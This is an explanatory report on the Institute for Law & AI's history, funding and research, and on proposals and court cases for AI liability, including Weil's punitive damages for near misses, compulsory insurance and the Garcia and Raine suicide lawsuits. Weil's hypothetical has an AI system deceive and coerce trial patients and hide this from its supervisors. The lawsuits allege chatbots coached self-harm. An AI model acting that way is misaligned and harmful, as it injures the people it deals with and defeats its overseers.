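LawAI now runs three such events a year. In 2025 they had more than 200 participants, including law professors from New York and Iowa. The Iowa professor, Mihailis Diamantis, wrote that he left with ideas for papers and collaborations.

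### From future generations to AI

The idea for the Legal Priorities Project came out of an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School, and the organization was founded in 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI*. The project spent $50,388 that year and paid no salaries.

Legal Priorities Inc originally had a much broader focus than AI. Its tax filing for 2022, reproduced in Intellispect's *Legal Priorities Inc*, gives that focus as "the protection of future generations". The organization's researchers surveyed legal academics about protecting future generations, studied whether people in different cultures support such protection, and worked on the law of extreme climate change and biological risks.

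It also ran a writing competition on cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies use to decide whether a regulation is worth its cost. A small chance of an enormous disaster is hard to include in such an analysis, and six papers on how to include it won prizes of $2,500 to $30,000. The overall winner, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, had been one of the organization's fellows in 2021, but the entries were anonymous and its staff did not judge them.

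The Legal Priorities Project had seven peer-reviewed papers accepted in 2022, with the equivalent of 3.6 full-time researchers. It considered this much more than a typical academic group of its size would produce. It also began talking to policymakers about what research would help them, and said these conversations improved its choice of projects.

The organization began moving toward AI that year. For 2023 it planned to make AI risk central, write more reports and blog posts for policymakers, and ideally hire a senior researcher with a background in US law. In June 2023, Open Philanthropy gave the organization $170,000 and still described the group's subject as existential risks from both AI and biosecurity threats. The mission statement in Charity Navigator's *Legal Priorities Inc* now mentions only AI.

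### LawAI's three teams

LawAI divides its research among three teams. The US team works on current policy, studying what powers regulators have, how governments can base rules on computing power, and how liability and insurance apply to AI. It produced seven publications in 2025, and it also drafts model legislation and briefs legislative staff.

The EU team concentrates on the parts of the AI Act that cover general-purpose models. Since early 2026 it has been publishing a commentary on those parts with the University of Cambridge and a dozen outside contributors. European lawyers use such commentaries as reference works, so a good one can influence how regulators and courts read an untested law.

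The Legal Frontiers team looks further ahead, and its main proposal is "law-following AI", which would require AI agents to refuse to break certain laws even when their users tell them to. Ordinary liability makes a person pay after an agent causes harm, whereas this approach is meant to stop the agent beforehand. Christoph Winter, LawAI's director, told the European Parliament that it would also be democratic, because voters can change laws but not a company's private values. The agent would still need to know what the law requires, and lawyers often disagree about that. A follow-up paper applies the idea to treaties, since countries could make their promises more credible by using agents that refuse to violate them.

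One of the team's summer fellows, the economist Henry Thompson, used a simple model to argue that an AI agent with strange goals might still behave normally if it has a limited budget and governments can punish it. In that case, better institutions could partly make up for failures to give AI systems the right goals. The argument seems weakest for the most capable agents, which might be able to avoid punishment.

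### What LawAI reports for 2025

LawAI reports that in 2025 it grew from 20 to 28 staff and produced more than 30 publications. These range from short commentaries to a book from Oxford University Press, so the total is a poor measure of how much research it did.

LawAI says applications to its fellowships rose 9.5-fold, from 638 in 2024 to 6,089 in 2025. But the 2025 figure apparently includes a new winter fellowship as well as the summer one. The summer fellowship alone had 4,971 applications, which LawAI calls a 6.8-fold increase. That implies about 731 applications the year before, more than the 638 it reports for all of 2024. Applications to the summer fellowship therefore grew seven- or eightfold. GovAI had a 14-fold increase a year earlier, so much of LawAI's growth probably reflects wider interest in AI careers.

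As an adviser to the European AI Office, Winter worked on the safety and security chapter of its code of practice. The code is a voluntary guide that helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. LawAI does not identify any passage that changed because of his advice, which may have been confidential.

LawAI's influence on the AI Office shows more clearly in the Office's staff. Two former LawAI research scholars started work there in 2025, and two more and a former summer fellow had accepted offers for 2026. Five people matter more to the AI Office than they would to most government bodies because it is short of specialists. Winter told the European Parliament that the Office lacked the capacity it needed, while his institute was training people who could work there. This is not improper, but it gives LawAI a stake in the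 Office's growth.

LawAI still depends on universities. Winter teaches at Cambridge, and nine of LawAI's twelve research affiliates, including Kolt, have university posts. Weil is a non-resident senior fellow. LawAI gets these scholars' expertise without having to employ them all full-time, and their universities give them the job security that a nonprofit can't.

### Who pays for LawAI

LawAI spent $5.1 million in 2025, about 71% of it on staff. It says its donors are diverse but doesn't name them in its annual report or on its fundraising page, *Support us*. ProPublica's *Legal Priorities Inc* has figures for earlier years from the accounts that American charities must file with the tax authorities.

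| Year | Contributions | Fees for services | Expenses | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $156,499 | $0 | $50,388 | $106,111 |
| 2021 | $750,428 | $0 | $439,049 | $413,824 |
| 2022 | $1,458,617 | $0 | $1,144,643 | $727,798 |
| 2023 | $870,664 | $92,650 | $1,116,668 | $225,945 |
| 2024 | $7,701,541 | $151,273 | $2,055,293 | $6,023,466 |

The main early donor was the Future Fund, which had given nearly $1.2 million by July 2022. The fund's money came from FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which collapsed that November. In 2023 contributions fell by 40%, and Open Philanthropy's $170,000 was equal to about a fifth of the year's total. By the end of the year the organization had enough left for about ten weeks of spending.

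Besides this grant, Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 for a summer fellowship and $34,000 for research on possible lawsuits in South Asia about animal rights, pandemic prevention and AI safety. The three grants total $279,000, less than 3% of the $10.9 million that LawAI received in contributions from 2020 to 2024.

The true share could be much higher. Grantable's *Legal Priorities Inc* compiles LawAI's income from its funders' tax filings, and the largest entry by far is $4,974,689 from the National Philanthropic Trust in 2024. The trust manages donor-advised funds, which let people give money to the trust and later recommend where it should go. Its tax filing lists the trust as the giver, so the original donor can stay anonymous.

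The trust also paid LawAI $34,000 in 2023, exactly the amount of Open Philanthropy's litigation grant. If this was the same money, Open Philanthropy has used the trust to pay LawAI at least once. But many other donors use the trust, so the matching amounts don't establish who gave the $5 million. If the $5 million came from Open Philanthropy or its main donors, their share of LawAI's contributions through 2024 would be about 48%. Another $2.4 million of the 2024 contributions doesn't appear in Grantable's list.

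Some of the money may have come from donors who followed a recommendation by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. In its profile *Institute for Law & AI (LawAI)*, Founders Pledge argues that lawmakers need legal expertise to write AI rules that are clear and can survive a challenge in court. It also says that LawAI could use considerably more funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another early donor, has apparently stopped supporting LawAI, which is not among its recommendations for 2026. Those recommendations include two other legal groups, one of which, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, is to receive $553,000 from Moskovitz.

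An institute that advises regulators should name its main donors, as GovAI names several of its own. LawAI's filings also don't identify the clients who paid it $151,273 for services in 2024. That was only 2% of its income, but a reader of its work on AI regulation would want to know whether any of the money came from AI companies.

LawAI's board offers some outside oversight. Two of its four members work at other AI governance organizations: Robert Trager at the Oxford Martin initiative and Jonas Freund at GovAI. Both organizations have received much larger grants from Open Philanthropy. The other two members are Winter and Eric Martínez, whom LawAI was still paying as its treasurer in 2024. In 2022, two of the five directors, Cullen O'Keefe and Jade Leung, worked at OpenAI. Both left the board in September 2023, and O'Keefe is now LawAI's director of research.

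LawAI expects its staff to grow by half in each of the next two years, to about 63 people. If costs rise in proportion, it will need more than $11 million a year and will have to find several more donors or a few very generous ones.

### How law reviews choose and publish articles

Law professors build their careers mainly on articles in law reviews. Students run most American law reviews and choose the articles, often without asking outside experts, though some leading reviews also consult professors.

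An author can send the same article to dozens of law reviews at once, which most peer-reviewed journals forbid. When one review makes an offer, the author asks more prestigious reviews to decide before the offer expires. The author may do this several times before accepting. In its 2022 report, the Legal Priorities Project listed an article that several law reviews had accepted while others were still considering it.

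Law reviews fill most of their space in two rounds, around February and August, so an author who finishes in April may do best to wait. After accepting an article, the student editors check its footnotes, which may number several hundred. The article often takes most of a year to appear. For example, researchers affiliated with LawAI released an article on the openness of AI models in August 2025, and the *Wisconsin Law Review* scheduled it for 2026. Books can take longer. Matthijs Maas signed the contract for LawAI's Oxford University Press book in 2022, when he already had a doctoral thesis to base it on, and the book came out in 2025.

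If a senator introduces an AI bill in October, a professor who writes quickly could submit an article about it in February, accept a journal's offer in March and see it in print the following winter. By then the Senate may have heavily amended the bill or dropped it. Many legal scholars post drafts online so that readers, including officials, can use them sooner, but nobody has checked the footnotes at that stage.

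LawAI handles urgent questions separately from its academic articles. When a draft executive order on state AI laws leaked in November 2025, LawAI published a commentary that same month. Its article on law-following AI went to the *Fordham Law Review*, which suits a proposal that doesn't depend on any particular bill. A junior professor is less free to divide work this way, because a memo that helps a Senate office before a vote may count for little toward tenure. LawAI's salaried researchers don't have to worry about tenure, so an institute is better suited than a law school to advising on pending bills.

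Student editors are also better able to check whether a footnote supports a sentence than whether a claim about AI is true. An article can therefore be published with a mistaken assumption about, say, how reliably developers can train a model to refuse illegal requests. A legal research group can reduce this risk by asking a computer scientist to read the draft before it goes to law reviews.

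## Designing liability for harms too large to pay for

If an AI system caused a disaster costing trillions of dollars, its developer would go bankrupt and most victims would get little or nothing. Because the developer can't pay more in damages than it has, the prospect of lawsuits gives it too little reason to prevent the disaster. Gabriel Weil, the Touro law professor whose research Open Philanthropy supported with a small grant, has proposed a way to fix this within tort law.

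### The Hand formula and strict liability

Economists who study law treat liability mainly as a way to make people careful. They often start from a 1947 case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is negligent for skipping a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident, and L is the loss it would cause.

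A developer is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose an extra safety test would lower the chance of a $50 million accident from 1% to 0.5%, reducing the expected loss by $250,000. A developer that skips the test is negligent if the test costs $200,000, but not if it costs $300,000.

A court can easily apply this formula to a barge without an attendant, but AI developers still disagree about which precautions work. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that negligence law would therefore push developers to adopt only well-established safety practices and would give them no reason to look for better ones.

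Under strict liability, a developer pays for every accident it causes, so it has reason to weigh precautions itself and take any that costs less than the harm it prevents, even one that no court has heard of. Strict liability also affects how much a company does, because each additional user adds to the developer's expected bill. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing when its model causes harm, however many users the model has.

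### When regulation works better

Strict liability has this effect only if the developer can pay and victims can sue. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, used four questions to compare liability with safety regulation. The table applies them to advanced AI.

| Shavell's question | Liability works worse when | Advanced AI |
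|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The regulator knows more than the company | Developers usually know more, which favors liability |
| Can the company pay? | The harm exceeds its assets | A large developer could pay for most accidents but not for a catastrophe |
| Will anyone sue? | The harm is widespread, slow to appear or hard to trace | Victims could trace a failed power grid more easily than damage to an election |
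| What does the system cost to run? | Lawsuits cost more than supervising every company | There are few frontier developers to supervise, so either could be cheaper |

Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay "judgment-proof". Regulation can help with such defendants because they have to obey the rules before anything goes wrong, whatever their assets. Shavell didn't think either liability or regulation was always better, and he expected that they would often work best together.

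Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and GovAI's Markus Anderljung applied similar reasoning to AI in the online journal *Lawfare* in 2024, arguing that tort law should mostly fill gaps until there is meaningful regulation. Weil's essay is a reply to them. He thinks regulators have a harder task than courts because nobody knows how to make very capable AI systems safe, so no agency can write down the necessary steps. He said on the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that a regulator has to know both how large the risks are and what to do about them, while a court only has to estimate the risks.

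This answers Shavell's question about knowledge but not his question about whether the company can pay, which Weil's main proposal is meant to answer.

### Weil's proposal

Weil (2024) makes the proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Open Philanthropy's record of the Touro grant gives no date and names no paper, so it doesn't show that the grant paid for this one. Weil's LawAI fellowship is better documented. The Institute for Law & AI's *Prof Gabriel Weil* lists it as current, as did Harvard College (2026) when announcing his talk. However, the International Center for Law & Economics' *Gabriel A. Weil* puts it before he joined Touro. In Touro Law's *Faculty Spotlight Gabriel Weil*, he credits an unnamed fellowship with teaching him the technical side of AI risk. He found that non-lawyers were already discussing liability for AI but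 ignoring existing tort law.

Weil's first step is to have courts treat training and deploying advanced AI as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, which would make developers strictly liable. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as familiar examples of such activities, which are uncommon and can do great harm to others even when people are careful. A developer could object that millions of people use AI every day, and that courts rarely apply this rule to common activities such as driving. Weil's argument is stronger for training frontier models, which only a few companies do.

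If one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells it, strict liability would apply to each company whose own step was abnormally dangerous. In many states the victim could collect the full amount from any one of the liable companies, which could then seek contributions from the others.

To address harm too large for anyone to pay for, Weil would use punitive damages in "near-miss" cases, where an AI system causes a fairly small harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe. Punitive damages are added to the victim's compensation to punish or deter.

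Weil imagines an AI system recruiting patients for a risky drug trial. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people and hides this from its human supervisors. One hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that releasing the system created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would add punitive damages of $20 million for each patient, or $2 billion in total.

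This example leaves out the developer's uncertainty about whether a near miss will happen and lead to a lawsuit. If the chance of both were only 1%, a $2 billion penalty would add $20 million to the developer's expected costs. The award would have to be 100 times larger to raise those costs by the full $2 billion. Weil told AXRP that courts should spread the expected harm across the cases where victims can collect, which implies a correction of this kind.

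The last step is compulsory insurance, with the required coverage rising as models become more dangerous. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do, and the developer could release the model only if an insurer agreed to cover that amount or investors supplied enough capital. Developers who don't believe in catastrophic risk would ignore the threat of punitive damages, but they would still have to persuade an insurer with its own money at stake to cover them.

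As Weil understands it, insurance policies currently cover at most about $10 billion, or about 1,000 deaths at the $10 million per life that American regulators use. In his paper, he assumes that insurance could cover up to $1 trillion. He would start with a lower limit and raise it for developers who show that they can buy more coverage. The limit matters because punitive damages have to account for all the harm above it.

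### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer worth $100 billion is about to release a model that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm and a 1% chance of causing a related accident that costs $50 million.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm from the catastrophe | $10 trillion ÷ 10,000 | $1 billion |
| Expected payment by the developer | $100 billion ÷ 10,000 | $10 million |
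| Expected harm the developer can ignore | $1 billion − $10 million | $990 million |
| Punitive damages needed per accident | $990 million ÷ 1% | $99 billion |
| Ratio of punitive damages to the loss | $99 billion ÷ $50 million | 1,980 to 1 |

Suppose the developer could spend $50 million to remove both risks, sparing society an expected loss of $1 billion. Under ordinary strict liability, the developer would not spend the money, because it would save only $10 million on the catastrophe and $500,000 on the smaller accident. Weil's punitive damages would lead it to make the investment.

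The scheme barely works in this example, however, because punitive damages and compensation come to $99.05 billion, nearly everything the developer owns. If the accident had a 0.5% chance instead of 1%, the punitive damages would have to be $198 billion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. More generally, if a catastrophe would cost 100 times what a developer owns, near misses have to be about 99 times as likely as the catastrophe for Weil's scheme to make up for the harm the developer couldn't pay for. Weil accepts that punitive damages work poorly when developers expect few near misses.

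Paying the full $99 billion to people who had suffered $50 million in losses would give them a windfall. Weil would put part of such awards into a fund for AI safety, which would reduce that windfall.

### Constitutional limits on punitive damages

Calandrillo (2012) traces how the US Supreme Court came to limit punitive damages under the Constitution's due process guarantee. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Court told judges to consider how bad the defendant's conduct was, how the award compares with the harm, and what civil penalties the law sets for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected a punitive award 145 times the compensation. According to the Court's summary on FindLaw, few punitive awards above a single-digit ratio to compensation will satisfy due process.

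At a nine-to-one ratio, the largest punitive award in the worked example would be $450 million. With a 1% chance of an accident, that award would add $4.5 million to the developer's expected costs, less than half a percent of the missing $990 million.

The Court did not set an absolute limit, and it allowed judges to consider "potential harm" as well as actual harm. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it had upheld punitive damages of $10 million on a loss of $19,000, a ratio of 526 to 1, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. An award of $99 billion would be only about 1% of a potential harm of $10 trillion.

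But the potential harm that counts is harm to the plaintiff. The Court made this clear in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), ruling that juries can't punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. They may consider the danger to others only in judging how bad the conduct was. A patient in Weil's drug trial could therefore point out that the AI system might have killed her, but she could not collect for a million strangers who might also have died. This seems a more serious obstacle to his proposal than the ratio.

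*State Farm at Three*, a review of how lower courts applied the 2003 decision, criticizes several for using "dubious notions" of potential harm to keep large awards within a single-digit ratio. A FindLaw commentary notes that the Court rejected the "total harm" approach, which sets punitive damages high enough to make a whole scheme unprofitable. Weil's proposal extends that approach to harm that never happened.

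Weil admits that courts are reluctant to approve high ratios, though he says some precedents support them. He also admits that current law requires malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could rarely prove in AI cases. He responds that punitive damages exist because compensation alone deters too little, as is clearly the case when a risk is uninsurable. He argues that state courts could drop this requirement themselves, and that state legislatures or Congress could do so by statute.

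This works for the malice requirement, but neither a state court nor Congress can override due process. A legislature could still make large punitive awards more likely to survive due process review by setting large civil penalties for creating uninsurable risks, since judges compare punitive damages with such penalties. It could also have the government collect the money directly, but then the deterrent would no longer come from tort law.

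### What a jury would have to estimate

Even without constitutional limits, jurors would have to quantify the risk of a catastrophe that didn't happen. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, they would estimate the expected harm as a reasonable person would have, given what the developer knew or should have known. They would not need to find the catastrophe's true probability. Experts for each side would testify, and several estimates might be reasonable.

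The economist Robin Hanson suggested limiting jurors' discretion with a fixed formula, under which damages would rise with the number of items ticked on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil finds the formula arbitrary and doubts that many of the items have yes-or-no answers. He thinks jurors would have one advantage over a regulator, because they would be judging a system that had already failed in a particular way.

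Weil also argues that jurors don't have to be precise as long as their errors roughly cancel out, but this isn't true when awards are close to what the developer can pay. Suppose half of juries award nothing and the other half award $198 billion. The average is $99 billion, the right amount in the worked example. But the developer can't pay more than $100 billion, so it expects to pay about $50 billion per accident, and the penalty loses half its effect.

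Developers might also learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. Replying to a reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed this was a real danger. He would tie punitive damages to how much preventing the smaller harm also reduces the larger risk. If the cheapest fix halves the chance of an accident but makes a catastrophe only 5% less likely, a simple version of this rule would cut the award to a tenth of its original size, or $9.9 billion. Developers would then have less reason to pay for superficial fixes, but they could go back to ignoring most of the catastrophic risk.

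The scheme would not cover some harms. If an American company published a model that helped Chinese developers catch up, and a rival American company then rushed out a dangerous system, a court would not hold the first company responsible. Weil accepts that such cases may need direct regulation, and that tort law would be much less effective if governments took over AI development.

### The nuclear precedent

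The nuclear power industry faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when American utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required utilities to carry insurance and limited their liability. Insurers pooled their money to provide the coverage. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes the limit as the maximum insurance available to the industry. Since a 1975 amendment, all reactor operators have had to contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's policy covers.

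Other countries also combine several sources of money. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the Paris Convention on nuclear liability provides at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from member states jointly, or €1.5 billion altogether.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Cristian Trout (2024) proposes a similar system for AI. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. Nobody else would be liable, so insurers could concentrate their money on one policy instead of covering every company in the supply chain. Trout thanks Weil and LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold for feedback on the paper.

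Trout points out that bankruptcy already limits what developers can pay. A liability cap well above that amount, combined with compulsory insurance, would increase the money available to victims, even though a cap appears to favor developers. He doubts that raising a cap far beyond $200 billion would make developers more careful, though it might make them scale back their activity.

Weil rejects Price-Anderson as a model because it leaves the public to bear the largest losses. He thinks this may be tolerable for nuclear power, where regulators know how to make plants safe, but not for AI. In the worked example, a $200 billion cap would limit the developer and insurer's combined expected liability for the catastrophe to $20 million, leaving the public to bear the other $980 million of expected harm.

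For that remainder, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers against disasters private insurers can't cover and charge them according to the risk. In the example, the fee would be $980 million. The developer would pay it before any accident, so the scheme doesn't depend on near misses or enormous punitive awards.

It does need an estimate of the risk, which Trout would get by surveying experts, including the developers themselves. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted, which is supposed to encourage honesty. But a developer that got the estimate lowered from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 would save $490 million. The survey would have to offer very large rewards or give each developer's answer little weight.

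Another way to find more money is "shared residual liability", a plan described in Oxford Law Blogs (2025) under which frontier AI companies would jointly owe whatever one of them could not pay. This would give them a reason to monitor one another. But five companies worth $100 billion each could pay only $500 billion in total, so in the example they would together take into account just $50 million of the $1 billion in expected harm.

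### Insurers as monitors

Insurance can also make people careless, because someone else pays for their accidents. The case for compulsory AI insurance therefore depends on whether insurers would make developers safer. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that they could, under the right conditions. GovAI supported this research. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject, but he says it did not pay for the article.

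His best evidence is from nuclear power. The insurers' pool, American Nuclear Insurers, sends engineers to inspect reactors and adjusts premiums based on what they find. Its ratings match fairly well with those of the government regulator and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the regulator, which led to the removal of the utility's top executives. Operators have to belong to the institute to get coverage from their own mutual insurer.

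Nuclear insurers also seem to have judged the risk well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious reactor damage about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation. The government's estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years. A 1992 study of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer. They may have been partly lucky, since Trout notes elsewhere that insurers charge extra when a risk is uncertain, so their premiums would imply a higher risk than they believed.

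For AI, Trout recommends requiring only the few leading developers to buy insurance, and only for specific catastrophic risks. Each would need at least about $2 billion of coverage, including for disasters that insurers usually exclude, such as attacks with biological weapons. Developers could not use an insurer they own, because it would have little reason to challenge them.

Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't offer this much coverage. After talking with insurers, Trout expects a few to sell up to a few hundred million dollars of coverage, at 6% to 10% of the policy limit per year, but expects very little to be available above $500 million. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. He would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, which would return any surplus to them and could borrow their engineers. If developers refused, he would have the government force insurers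 to create a pool.

Two billion dollars matters little to the solvency of the largest developers. Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurance could cover. He was less sure about OpenAI, which investors valued at $300 billion in March 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026). For companies of this size, the insurance would mainly help by providing an outside inspector with its own money at risk.

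However, an insurer with a $2 billion limit loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $3 billion or $10 trillion. It has good reason to prevent both, but no extra reason to prevent the larger one. If smaller disasters are more common, it will spend most of its effort on preventing those. Weil found the same weakness in developers' liability.

Trout discusses a criticism from Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that insurers could tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one, since cyber insurers have struggled to make that distinction among their own customers. Trout replies that insurers could still require specific precautions, as cyber insurers do when they insist on a second login step. They could also charge developers more for deploying their models widely, which would discourage reckless expansion even if the insurers knew little about the models.

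Other objections concern who pays and what the insurance covers. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect by making insurance much more expensive. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident", although several states have begun to define catastrophic AI harms in legislation.

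Insurers have also done badly with dangers they didn't think of. During the Covid-19 pandemic, life insurers coped fairly well because they had always planned for epidemics, but business interruption insurers lost heavily because they had not expected long lockdowns. Before the September 11 attacks, standard commercial policies typically covered terrorism at no extra charge. An AI catastrophe could easily take a form that nobody has priced, so Trout suggests the law require AI insurers to search systematically for new threats, perhaps together with the government.

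## How courts and legislatures treat AI liability

Until a court or legislature makes the changes Weil and Trout want, a developer whose model contributes to a disaster would face ordinary state tort law, which judges have barely begun to apply to AI. A hypothetical case shows where the victims would probably win and where they would struggle.

Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to find a flaw in the software that controls a regional power grid and to write a program that exploits it. His attack blacks out the region for four days and destroys $40 million of the power company's transformers. Grocery stores throw out $60 million of spoiled food, and other businesses lose $900 million in sales. The criminal has no money, so the victims sue the chatbot's developer.

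Three works from organizations that Open Philanthropy has funded cover most of the legal questions:

- RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* is a 65-page primer from 2024 by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey. A law blog post, barnoldlaw's *AI Liability* (2024), reproduces its key findings. RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center has received Open Philanthropy money, but that doesn't show what paid for the primer.
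- The *Lawfare* article is by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. Two of the three worked at GovAI, and the article has no funding statement.
- The third is by Arnold (2023), in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, and presents the views of the Legal Priorities Project, now LawAI. Open Philanthropy had given the organization $170,000 in general support five months earlier, but the statement names no funder.

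### Duty and breach

The power company would most likely sue for negligence. The RAND primer concludes that the ordinary duty of care applies to AI developers without any new statute. The duty extends to strangers whom the developer foreseeably puts at risk, so it doesn't matter that the power company never used the chatbot.

To show a breach, the company has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Courts treat common practice in an industry as strong evidence of what is reasonable. If other leading developers test their models for hacking ability and watch for suspicious accounts, a developer that does neither will struggle to show it acted reasonably unless it has something comparably rigorous. Breaking a safety statute is even stronger evidence of negligence. Following every rule helps the developer but doesn't guarantee it will win.

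Much of the evidence would be in the developer's files, and getting it is expensive. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan proposes that a jury could infer a breach from the model's behavior alone if the model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong for a person, or clearly fails to perform safely. In the blackout case, the developer might reply that its model hadn't malfunctioned because it did exactly what the criminal asked.

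### Causation and the criminal's role

The power company must also show that the attack would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. Chat records could prove this, but the company would first have to find out that the attacker had used AI and which model he had used. The developer could argue that the attacker would have succeeded anyway with a competitor's model or one he could download for free.

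Even if the power company proves all this, the developer will say that the criminal caused the blackout. Under the modern approach, another person's crime breaks the legal link only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Developers would find it hard to call hacking unforeseeable when several of them publicly warn about it. Ramakrishnan quotes Anthropic's claim that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. But according to the findings on barnoldlaw, many of these dangers have never materialized, which could help a developer argue that it did not foresee them.

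Foreseeability is also flexible. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because holding the defendant liable seems unfair. Some courts have openly protected gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such lawsuits would harm society. States have disagreed about guns and could disagree about AI too.

Arnold worried that developers would escape liability at this step. He asked Congress to make developers, and some companies that deploy their models, strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure, much as it has for releases of hazardous chemicals. The power company would then not have to prove a breach of duty. But Congress would also have to specify that the attacker's crime is no defense, or the developer could make the same causation argument.

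### Product status and recoverable losses

The power company could also claim that the chatbot is a defective product. Product liability is stricter than negligence in many states, but Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts have usually not treated it as a product unless it is part of a physical object. Even if courts did treat software as a product, product liability generally covers only things a company sells or distributes. Negligence can cover harm from a model that its developer is using internally or that somebody has stolen, but product liability would not.

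Weil prefers to reach strict liability through the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, but courts seldom apply that rule to a dangerous object once its maker has sold it or given up control of it. The power company could answer that the chatbot never left the developer's servers. That answer would not work for a model whose developer had published its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

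Even if the victims win, they can recover purely financial losses under negligence law only in narrow circumstances. The power company could recover $40 million and the grocers $60 million, but the businesses that only lost sales would probably get nothing. The developer would then pay $100 million for $1 billion of harm. Judges also sometimes limit awards because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair. The developer could therefore have too little reason to be careful even if it could easily afford to pay for all the harm, so compulsory insurance alone would not solve the problem.

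### What courts have decided

Most AI harm cases so far concern conversations with chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the company behind the app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed, and was not yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

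When a judge refuses to dismiss a case, the plaintiff may try to prove her allegations. Garcia never had to prove hers, because Character.AI and Google settled her case and four related ones in January 2026. The ruling is therefore a preliminary decision by one trial judge, which other courts don't have to follow.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine say ChatGPT coached him to kill himself. They sued in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI denied causing his death. It said ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

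A San Francisco judge combined 12 such cases for joint handling in early 2026 and paused them until they had a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). An order from the Superior Court of California (2026) lists *Raine* among them. No court appears to have ruled on OpenAI's liability in *Raine* since then. More cases have followed. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three, one over the suicide of a 15-year-old and two over alleged psychosis.

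Some plaintiffs argue breach by comparing a developer's safeguards against copyright violations with its weaker safeguards against other harms. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes the death of Bowen Wan after ChatGPT allegedly gave her a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure medication. Her parents point out that OpenAI's rules firmly forbid ChatGPT to reproduce copyrighted text but treat medical advice less strictly. The Raines make the same comparison between copyrighted text and conversations about self-harm. The power company could also use this argument if the developer blocked copyright violations more firmly than hacking.

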